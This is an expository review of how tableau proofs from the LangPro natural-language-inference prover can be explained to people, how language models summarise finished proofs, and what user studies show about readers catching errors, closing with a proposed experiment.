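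With a shortcut, the reader has to accept more at once, though people may find some shortcuts easier than the steps they replace. Anyone who doubts a shortcut can write out the ordinary steps and check them once, then rely on it in later proofs. A shortcut shouldn't cover the whole proof, because the reader would then see only the verdict.

Turning formulas back into words is riskier. "Every man loves some woman" has two logical forms in Abzianidze's slides:

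```
every man (λx. some woman (λy. love y x))
some woman (λy. every man (love y))
```

In the first, different men may love different women, while in the second, they all love the same one. A program that prints either one in the sentence's own words produces "Every man loves some woman", so the first line of the proof would look right even if the prover used the wrong one. The error about the man with no hat, where "no hat" was in the wrong position, would also be invisible in the first line. A reader might notice it further down, but anyone who can read the notation would see it immediately in the formula.

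Abzianidze's format pairs the words with a machine-readable version that identifies each phrase by its position in the text. In "Few birds fly", for example, "fly" begins after the tenth character. Positions let a program compare two explanations exactly, without deciding whether two differently worded phrases mean the same thing. They also let a reader trace a phrase to its source, which is useful for an entry like "many birds fly", whose words come from two sentences. But they don't show how the words combine, so they wouldn't distinguish the two readings about the men and the women.

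### When a shorter proof is still the same proof

A shortened proof is still faithful if each remaining entry follows from earlier ones by one of LangPro's rules or a fixed sequence of them, and every branch still closes. It then contains enough to establish the verdict.

A shortened proof may not contain every way of establishing the verdict. Suppose the premise is that a pug barked and growled, and the hypothesis is that a dog made a noise. A shortened proof might use only the fact that barking is making a noise. A reader who rejected that fact might think they had refuted the verdict, but the prover could close the same branch using the fact that growling is making a noise. To find out whether an objection changes the verdict, the reader has to remove the disputed fact and run the prover again.

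Leaving out a branch is a more serious omission. Someone could explain the contradiction between "Many birds hover high" and "Few birds fly" by pointing out only that "many" and "few" exclude each other. This is true and appears in the proof, but it isn't enough, since "Many birds swim" doesn't contradict "Few birds fly". The explanation also needs the branch that connects hovering with flying. An explanation that gives only the most striking step can therefore be true and come entirely from the proof, yet fail to support the verdict. If an explanation adds a reason that isn't in the proof, it is a new argument, and checking it no longer tells the reader whether the original proof was sound.

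### Language models that explain finished proofs

A language model can do any of these things when putting a proof into prose. Jobanputra and colleagues tested nine models on proofs that automated reasoners had already produced, so the models only had to explain them. The models explained 50 proofs about cell lines for a 10th-grade student, 50 about recipes for a 6th-grade student, and 50 about drones for a drone pilot.

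Each model had to choose up to three steps that contributed most to the conclusion, summarize the proof, and write the reader a message of no more than 15 to 20 words. Two graduate-level students did the same tasks for comparison.

For the first task, the researchers measured each chosen step's distance from the conclusion and divided it by the greatest distance in that proof, so the conclusion scores 0 and the most distant step scores 1. The students' choices averaged about 0.4 and came from all parts of the proofs. Most models strongly preferred steps near the conclusion, and three of them sometimes chose the conclusion itself. The models' choices exactly matched the students' 11% to 43% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. Jobanputra and colleagues consider exact matching a crude measure, since different sets of steps can be equally informative.

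The preference matters most for the drones. In the proof about a detached propeller, the last few steps only turn a damage warning into a general warning and then into warning level 5, while the propeller appears in earlier steps. A small model, SmolLM3-3B, wrote a message that was close to the proof but useless to a pilot, because it attributed the damage warning to "warningofdronedamage(d)", which is just the warning's name in the proof.

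Five people then rated the summaries and messages of four models, along with the students' own, on a scale from 1 to 5. Faithfulness here means that the proof supports what the text says, and coverage means that the text includes the main conclusion and the reasons for it:

| Writer | Summary: faithfulness | Summary: coverage | Message: faithfulness | Message: coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
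| Students | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.24 | 4.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 3.84 | 4.44 | 3.46 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 3.86 | 4.63 | 4.11 | 4.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 3.65 | 3.67 | 3.69 |

These averages don't show how often a model gets key facts wrong. In the rating guide, a 5 for faithfulness means that the proof fully supports the summary, and a 2 means that the summary misstates key facts. A model could average 4.00 by making minor slips in every summary, or by writing two perfect summaries for each one that gets a key fact wrong. The second model would be much more dangerous to rely on. The models tested are small or fairly old, so current ones would probably do better.

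Of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the most faithful messages but had the lowest coverage. One of its messages was just "Cell derivation from Mus musculus" (the house mouse). A very short explanation makes few claims that could be wrong, but it gives the reader little to check.

Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly wrote "equivalent" where the proof showed only that one class was included in another. The same error in explaining a tableau proof would turn "every pug is a dog" into "pugs and dogs are the same thing". A reader would reject the explanation, and perhaps the verdict, although the proof was correct. A model could also make the opposite mistake by replacing a false fact in the proof with a sensible one, and the reader would approve a step that the prover never took.

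Jobanputra and colleagues also asked an expert to rate messages for 20 drone proofs where a model had chosen steps near the conclusion. Three of the four models scored lower for appropriateness than they had in the main study. The messages often gave the warning level and left out a cause. However, the main study's averages came from five raters and all three subjects, so some of the difference may be due to the expert or the drone proofs.

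### What checks the explanation?

In this study, only the human raters compared the explanations with the proofs. They agreed closely about how faithful the explanations were, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But they had to read the proofs to judge this, and the explanations were meant to spare people that work. A developer could have experts check a sample, which would show how often a model makes mistakes but not whether a particular explanation contains one.

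The automatic scores measured how closely each text resembled a student's. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the two best models for summaries on all four scores, but the raters gave its summaries the lowest faithfulness of the four models they assessed. A summary can share most of its words with a good one and still be unfaithful, for example because "equivalent" is in the wrong place.

Another approach is to give the language model less freedom. Jobanputra and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Colombo and others for financial data, in which fixed templates determine which proof steps appear and the model only fills them in. The model cannot skip a step that the template includes, though it could still describe the step wrongly. One could also translate the explanation back into formulas and run a prover on them, but that translation could introduce new errors.

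The four explanations that Abzianidze proposes avoid the problem because a program can extract them directly from the proof. If a language model wrote one instead, a program could compare it with the extracted version phrase by phrase. This requires a supply of finished proofs. In a 2023 paper, Abzianidze announced that work had started on a "proof bank" of NLI problems with their formal proofs and explanations in several formats.

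The bank does not seem to have appeared yet. Utrecht University's publication list *Dr. Lasha Abzianidze PhD*, which runs to 2025, includes no paper or dataset for it, though it does list software such as the code for the Dutch prover. The bank could still exist unpublished or on a site the list doesn't cover.

A bank of tableau proofs would let researchers show people the same proof at different levels of detail and record which errors they find. For this, the bank would need to include faulty proofs as well as correct ones. It would be limited to entailments and contradictions at first, because Abzianidze leaves structured explanations of neutral verdicts to future research.

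## Whether proofs help people check a machine's inferences

A tableau written in words can show a reader a mistake, but the reader still has to notice it. Premise 5 of the argument for proofs is that readers who have the proof catch errors. Researchers have run more than a dozen studies of how people respond to proofs and similar explanations, but most did not measure whether people catch errors.

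### Six things a study can measure

Suppose LangPro proves that a man folding a sheet is folding a piece of paper, but the sentence is about laundry. The verdict is wrong because the prover used the wrong sense of "sheet". A reader could do well on most of the usual measures without noticing:

| Outcome | What a reader who missed the mistake might do |
|---|---|
| Reported understanding | Say that the proof was easy to follow |
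| Trust | Say that they would rely on the prover |
| Preference | Rank the tree above a paragraph of text |
| Comprehension | Answer correctly that the branch closes because sheets are paper |
| Predicting the output | See that every branch closes and correctly predict "entailment" |
| Catching a wrong verdict | Fail, because they accept the entailment |

Predicting the output is closer to checking than the four outcomes above it, since a reader who can't see how a proof leads to its verdict can hardly judge whether it should. But people can predict an output without being able to tell whether it is correct. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) separates explanations that help people predict a model's behaviour from those that help them judge whether a given answer is correct, which is the decision users face.

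Studies also have to measure false alarms along with caught errors, because a reader who rejects every verdict catches every error. False alarms matter a lot when the prover is precise. With learned relations, LangPro found about 1,450 correct proofs and 90 wrong ones on the SICK test problems. A reader who rejected half of the wrong verdicts and only 5% of the right ones would remove 45 errors but add about 72, making the final decisions less accurate than the prover's.

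### What ratings of understanding can show

If people rated their understanding of a tableau solver's worded steps highly, that would show that they found the steps approachable, but not that they could check a verdict. Unless some of the proofs contained errors, a participant who had misunderstood a step would have no reason to notice.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained deliberate flaws. Those who noticed a flaw reported much less trust in the model, but those who missed it reported about as much trust as people who had read a correct chain. A high trust rating therefore doesn't show whether a reader checked the steps.

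*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) tested a program that explains why a design for a car system violates its requirements. Thirteen engineers at Bosch answered questions about the raw output of a verification tool and then about the explained version. Most said that the explanation helped them understand the results better and more quickly. The study relied on the engineers' own reports of their understanding, and because everyone saw the raw output first, some of the improvement could have come from practice.

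In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten people who often work with formal logic and had them compare pairs of proofs for the same conclusion. In one comparison, seven of the ten found the individual steps easier in a longer proof with simple steps. But they disagreed about whether such proofs are easier to understand in general, and some preferred a short proof because it gives a better overview.

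### Eight studies of description-logic proofs

The longest series of experiments on logical proofs comes from a group in Dresden and Saarbrücken. The experiments use description logics, formal languages for defining the concepts of a subject such as medicine. A program can derive consequences from a set of such definitions, called an ontology, and some of them are surprising. For example, one medical ontology implied that amputating a finger is amputating a hand. A proof shows which definitions led to that conclusion.

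Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022), in *In the Head of the Beholder*, report the first four studies:

| Study | People | Material | Main result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| I | 16 | Medical proofs, as trees or text, long or short | People rated short proofs as easier |
| II | 101 | Proof tasks and a general reasoning test | The reasoning test predicted performance |
| III | 173 | Trees or text, interactive or static | People ranked trees higher but did no better with them |
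| IV | 108 | Simpler proofs, as trees or text | Average score of 2.30 out of 6, with no test of trees against text |

Study III had the most informative tasks. Participants had to say which statements could replace a step in the proof, or which parts of a summary were incorrect. The second task is similar to checking a language model's explanation of a tableau. Neither the shape of the proof nor interactivity measurably affected the scores.

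However, the tasks were so hard that participants averaged only 2.36 out of 12, and with scores this low, a real difference between the formats would have been difficult to detect. The researchers had used nonsense words to stop people from relying on what they already knew, so participants had to reason about sentences such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". Study IV replaced the nonsense words with letters, but the reasoning test no longer predicted performance, so the researchers did not compare the formats.

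The nonsense words were introduced because some participants in Study I had spotted a counterintuitive definition immediately, without looking at the proof, which made it harder to compare proof formats. This suggests that a list of the facts used may sometimes be enough for someone who wants to catch errors. For example, a reader would not need a tableau to object to the Dutch prover's fact that every cat is a dog. Alrabbaa and colleagues left it to future work to compare full proofs with just their premises, though they expected a larger effect there than between trees and text.

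*In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports four more studies. Two concern missing entailments, which are conclusions that a person might expect but that do not follow. For example, even if a pizza's listed ingredients are all vegetarian, it does not follow that the pizza is vegetarian unless the ontology also rules out other ingredients. A program can explain this with a counterexample, such as a pizza that also has ham, or by abduction, which here means suggesting the missing statement. Giving a counterexample corresponds to showing a reader the open branch of a tableau, and abduction corresponds to proposing the fact that would close it.

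In Study V, 63 computer science students saw an example of a missing entailment and then judged whether similar statements followed. One group received no explanation of the example:

| Explanation | Students | Average score out of 24 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 18 | 21.17 |
| Counterexample | 24 | 21.54 |
| Abduction | 21 | 20.81 |

The differences were not statistically significant, but the study could have missed a useful effect. The researchers had planned for 158 students, and those who took part found the tasks easy. Calculated from the reported averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of a counterexample runs from roughly one point worse to nearly two points better. The group without explanations lost fewer than three points on average, so the result is compatible with counterexamples preventing about two thirds of the mistakes, as well as with their doing some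 harm.

In the more realistic Study VI, eighteen people who regularly used an ontology editor had to repair ontologies so that a missing conclusion would follow. Sixteen preferred the abduction tool to no explanation, and fifteen preferred counterexamples to no explanation. Ten preferred abduction to counterexamples, while six preferred counterexamples. This gives some support to the idea that readers of an open tableau would like help finding the missing fact. The reported results are about preferences, though, and do not show that either tool led to better repairs.

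In Study VII, Borgwardt and colleagues tested whether people who know a subject need to see less of a proof. They recruited people online and showed each two proofs, one about magical artefacts and one from science fiction. Before one of the proofs, participants watched a video that explained the background for about half of its steps. Each proof started collapsed, and participants clicked to reveal the steps. Among the 95 people whose data the researchers kept, the video made no significant difference to the number of clicks, the time taken or the perceived difficulty.

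In Study VIII, interviews with seven people who knew some logic revealed problems with this design. Participants had to study the proof well enough to fill in blanks in a text about it, but were also told to open a step only when necessary, and they disagreed about which instruction mattered more. Some doubted what the video had told them and opened the whole proof anyway. Participants could also pass the comprehension test from the wording of the text alone, so a correct answer was not good evidence that they had read the proof, let alone checked it.

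None of the eight studies shows that proofs fail to help. Their tasks were often too hard, too easy or solvable without the proof, and the studies mostly compared one explanation with another. They do show that people's preference for a format is a poor guide to how well they perform with it.

Explaining a transparent system can improve users' measured performance. *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025) studies Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that a program uses to calculate probabilities. Experts regard these networks as transparent, but people have trouble understanding them. In a user study, people did better when the interface guided them through common patterns of inference in words, pictures or both than when they had only the standard interface. Even a complete and faithful record may therefore need to be presented well.

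### Predicting the verdict from a natural-logic proof

Two studies test whether people can work out a system's verdict from its proof. Both concern fact verification, in which a program decides whether some evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The task is close to NLI, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

*ProoFVer* (2021) presents a system in which a language model pairs each part of a claim with a part of the evidence and labels the relation between them. Fixed rules of natural logic then combine the relations into a verdict. For the claim "Southampton F.C. is a soccer team", the evidence describes Southampton F.C. as a professional association football club. The two names are equivalent and "is a soccer team" follows from the description, so the verdict is that the evidence supports the claim. The verdict therefore depends on the proof, as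 in LangPro, although a neural network chooses the relations.

Fifteen people, mostly doctoral students and researchers in computing, tried to predict the system's verdict. For some claims they saw only the evidence. For others they also saw the proof, with ordinary phrases such as "Evidence span contradicts the claim span" in place of logical symbols. They predicted these shares of the verdicts correctly:

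| System's verdict | Evidence only | Evidence and proof |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supported | 73.33% | 91.67% |
| Refuted | 70% | 86.67% |
| Not enough information | 65% | 66.67% |
| All verdicts | 69.44% | 81.67% |

The proofs seem to have helped with the first two verdicts but hardly with the third, which corresponds to neutral. Participants often filled gaps in the evidence with their own knowledge and concluded that the claim was true or false. A reader of an open tableau could do the same, for instance by assuming that the hedgehog is small.

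Two features of the study may exaggerate the benefit of proofs. People without a proof had to read all five sentences the system retrieved, while people with a proof saw only the sentences used in the proof, so some of the gain could come from having less to read. Also, the phrase "Evidence span refutes claim span" in a proof nearly reveals the verdict, so a reader could predict it without following the reasoning.

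In *QA-NatVer* (2023), six people predicted the verdicts of a newer system of the same kind from its proofs alone. They were right in 90% of cases, compared with 76.9% for ProoFVer's proofs. They also rated the new proofs more plausible, at 4.61 out of 5 compared with 4.16. These figures are rough because the study used only 20 claims.

A prediction task would not show whether people can catch a mistake. For example, ProoFVer failed on the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh. According to the evidence, the song is a single by DJ Fresh, which refutes the claim. ProoFVer failed to account for the word "mistakenly" and labelled the claim as supported. A person predicting ProoFVer's verdict would be correct to answer "supports", while a person checking it would need to reject that verdict and point to "mistakenly". Someone who skimmed the claim might therefore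 do better at prediction than someone who read it carefully.

### Can readers tell when a translation is wrong?

Many of the worst errors in NLI proofs arise before the proof begins, when a sentence is translated into a formula. The best evidence on whether people notice such errors comes from mathematics teaching. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates a student's written proof into Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. Lean checks each step, and a language model translates the formal version back into English so that the student can compare it with what they meant.

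Guo and colleagues analysed sessions with 23 students in a linear algebra course, none of whom could have written such a proof in Lean. Experts judged whether each formal step was faithful to the student's own step. The students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. This suggests that people can check a formal translation through its wording without learning the notation, which is encouraging for premise 5.

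The setting made the task easier in some ways. The students knew what they had meant, and after each round of feedback the researchers asked them whether the system had understood them, which someone working alone might never ask. The English version also came from the formal statement without access to the student's text, so it was less likely to repeat the original wording and hide a mistranslation. An English version of LangPro's logical forms would lack this advantage, because those forms keep the sentence's own words.

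Students missed errors because the translation sometimes silently corrected a formula when they had left out a small part of it. Lean then verified the corrected step, and the interface marked it green. Students looked first at the steps with error messages and sometimes never compared the green ones with what they had written. A reader of a tableau could likewise fail to check a branch marked "closed" if they take the word to mean that the branch is correct.

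Formal backing also increased trust among students who did not inspect it. When invited to read the Lean code, 20 of the 23 said it was useful to know that the code existed but that they learned nothing more they needed from reading it. One said, "I trust the system more because I know there is code behind". The other three found the comments in the code helpful. One of them discovered that a verified step was true only because both sides of an equation were zero, not for the reason the student had intended. Inspection is supposed to allow such discoveries, but they were rare.

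In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) also used Lean, but to help people understand finished proofs. Their interface lets a reader choose a number and see every step of a proof worked out for it. If the number violates one of the theorem's assumptions, the interface marks the step that fails. Sixteen students studied one set of proofs with the interface and another as plain text with a chatbot available.

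On most of the comprehension questions, answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the new interface and 1.67 with the chatbot. An instructor who did not know which tool each student had used also preferred the descriptions written with the interface. The two groups did not differ significantly at putting scrambled steps back in order. Both groups had the written proof, so the study compares two ways of supporting a reader and does not test whether having a proof helps. The proofs were also correct, so the study does not test whether readers can catch errors.

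The students tried an average of 10.8 examples with the interface but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions, which may explain why the interface helped. A tableau viewer could similarly let readers delete a word fact or replace "pug" with "poodle" and see at once whether the branches still close. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn, however, that readers may trust an error in such an interface because there is a formal proof behind it. They also mention an earlier project, e-Proofs. Students liked its annotated videos, but the videos did not improve measured comprehension.

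### Planted errors and over-reliance

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, come closer to testing whether the form of an explanation helps people find mistakes. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logical problems and present its reasoning in six formats, including a plain step-by-step chain, a plan followed by its execution, and a breakdown into smaller subproblems. They then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the explanations. Fifty people had to detect the error and say where it was.

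Participants preferred the formats with plans and subproblems, but they were better at finding errors with the plain chain. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct explanations, and to high trust with little willingness to check. A clear structure can therefore make an explanation more appealing without making its mistakes easier to find. None of the formats was a formal proof, so these results do not show that a tableau would do worse than plain text.

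*Critical or Compliant?* found that omissions were the type of error people had the most trouble noticing. A closed tableau gives some protection against omissions, because a prover cannot close a branch if a fact it needs is missing. But a faulty rule can leave out a possibility, as in the faulty proof about birds that hover high. Readers could in principle see this omission in the tree in words, but the result for chains of reasoning is a reason to doubt that most would.

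Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main ways to reduce it: encouraging users to consider the evidence for themselves, and helping them understand the system, for example through explanations. A tableau could serve either purpose, since it contains facts that a reader can judge independently and is also an argument for a verdict.

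Several experiments suggest that arguing for a verdict can lead people to accept wrong answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers with different kinds of supporting information. They were worse at detecting wrong answers when a language model's explanation also recommended a decision, though they did not report trusting the explanation more than the other material. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. Readers who know the notation may therefore still trust wrong answers too much.

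Evidence without a recommendation did better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people checking facts with an AI assistant. Showing them only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on items the assistant had judged correctly. On items it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, not a significant difference. No other form of assistance in the study helped when the assistant was right without doing harm when it was wrong.

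*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested another way to withhold the answer. Some participants saw a model's two best answers, while others answered smaller questions that were part of the problem. Seeing the two answers raised accuracy when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. The smaller questions did not produce this imbalance, but people who worked on them scored 25 percentage points lower on items the model had got right.

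A tableau would be a good source of such questions. Instead of showing the finished proof about the sheet, an interface could display the question "In this sentence, is the sheet a piece of paper?" The reader would judge the fact before learning that the verdict depended on it. This would use the proof's division into separate claims while reducing the pressure to agree. It would work less well for errors in how the facts are combined, because the answer to each question could be right even if a rule had been applied to it wrongly.

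### Do people already reason in tableaux?

One argument that tableaux should help is that they resemble ordinary thinking. According to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people reason by imagining situations in which the premises are true, and accept a conclusion if it holds in all of them. A tableau also explores possible situations, and its split for "A or B" is much like considering the two cases in turn. If the theory is right, readers should find a tableau more natural than a list of abstract rules.

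Tableaux only partly resemble mental models. The theory holds that people mostly represent what is true in a situation and tend to leave out what is false, but a tableau tracks both, and six of the 13 entries in the pug proof are marked false. To prove an entailment, the prover also starts by assuming that the hypothesis is false, which is not an obvious first step for someone picturing the premises. Every branch of a finished proof describes an impossible situation, so an open branch is a better match for a mental model.

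This suggests that the argument is stronger for neutral verdicts than for proofs. A counterexample is a single concrete situation that a reader can imagine, such as the pizza with ham. Study V gave students counterexamples of this kind and found no clear benefit, though it could have missed one. In Study VI, more people preferred the suggested missing statement. Neither result supports the argument much.

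The theory also predicts that reasoning becomes harder as the number of possibilities grows, and that people make mistakes because they overlook some of them. A tableau with eight branches should then be difficult to follow, and a reader might not notice that a split had left out a case. Other psychologists argue that people reason mainly by applying mental rules, in which case natural deduction might be the more familiar format. But even a format that matched human reasoning perfectly would not guarantee good checking, because it could make it easier for readers to accept the mistakes they usually make themselves.

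### An experiment with LangPro's own proofs

No published study appears to have tested whether LangPro's own proofs help people catch its errors. An experiment could do so by showing people LangPro's verdicts, some of them wrong, and varying what accompanies them. Each participant would see one of five formats:

- the sentences and the verdict alone
- the verdict with the word facts used in the proof
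- the verdict with the tree in words
- the verdict with the full proof
- the verdict with a short rationale written by a language model

The experiment needs a condition that shows only the verdict, because people can judge many NLI problems without help. Human accuracy on SICK averages around 84%, so a study that used only SICK's short sentences might show the same ceiling effect as Study V. The experiment should include harder problems, such as FraCaS problems with several premises, and a pilot should confirm that people without proofs get a fair number of them wrong.

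Half of the verdicts should be wrong, for reasons that LangPro's actual failures suggest. Different formats should help with different errors:

| Planted error | Example | Least detailed format that should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False word fact | Every cat is a dog | Word facts |
| Wrong sense of a word | A bed sheet counts as paper | Word facts, if the reader thinks of the right sense |
| Misused rule | "No birds hover high" leads to "No birds fly" | Tree in words |
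| Wrong logical form | "No hat" covers the whole sentence | Full proof |

Planting errors is better than collecting real ones, because LangPro produces few wrong proofs on SICK and some of the gold labels those proofs contradict are debatable. Experts would have to agree in advance on the right answer to every problem. A few proofs should also have a faulty step but a correct verdict, as when two identical parsing mistakes cancel out. These would show whether readers had checked the steps or only agreed with the verdict.

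Participants would accept or reject each verdict and, if they rejected it, mark the step they thought was wrong. The main results would be the share of wrong verdicts they rejected and the share of right verdicts they accepted. The researchers should also record how long each decision took, since reading a proof for ten minutes might help less than studying the sentences themselves for ten minutes.

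The study would need to be larger than most of its predecessors. Suppose readers reject 50% of wrong verdicts without a proof and 65% with one. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 170 judgements of wrong verdicts per format. If each person judged eight wrong verdicts, that would mean at least 22 people per format, and more in practice because one person's judgements are not independent. Borgwardt and colleagues recommend supervised sessions and participants who know the logic, or ordinary language if the participants are laypeople. Both groups would be worth testing, since a maintainer and an ordinary user need different things from a proof.

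The most useful comparison would be between the tree and the list of word facts. If readers of the tree catch more misused rules than readers of the list, without raising more false alarms, the structure of the proof helps with checking. If they do no better, a developer could show the facts alone. Comparing the tree with the language model's rationale would show whether a faithful explanation has any practical advantage over a plausible one.

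A positive result would still need a second test under realistic conditions. Half of the verdicts in the experiment would be wrong, so participants would soon learn to look for mistakes. Mistakes would be rarer in ordinary use. On SICK, only about 2% to 6% of LangPro's proofs lead to the wrong label, and someone who has read 30 correct proofs in a row may not read the next one closely.
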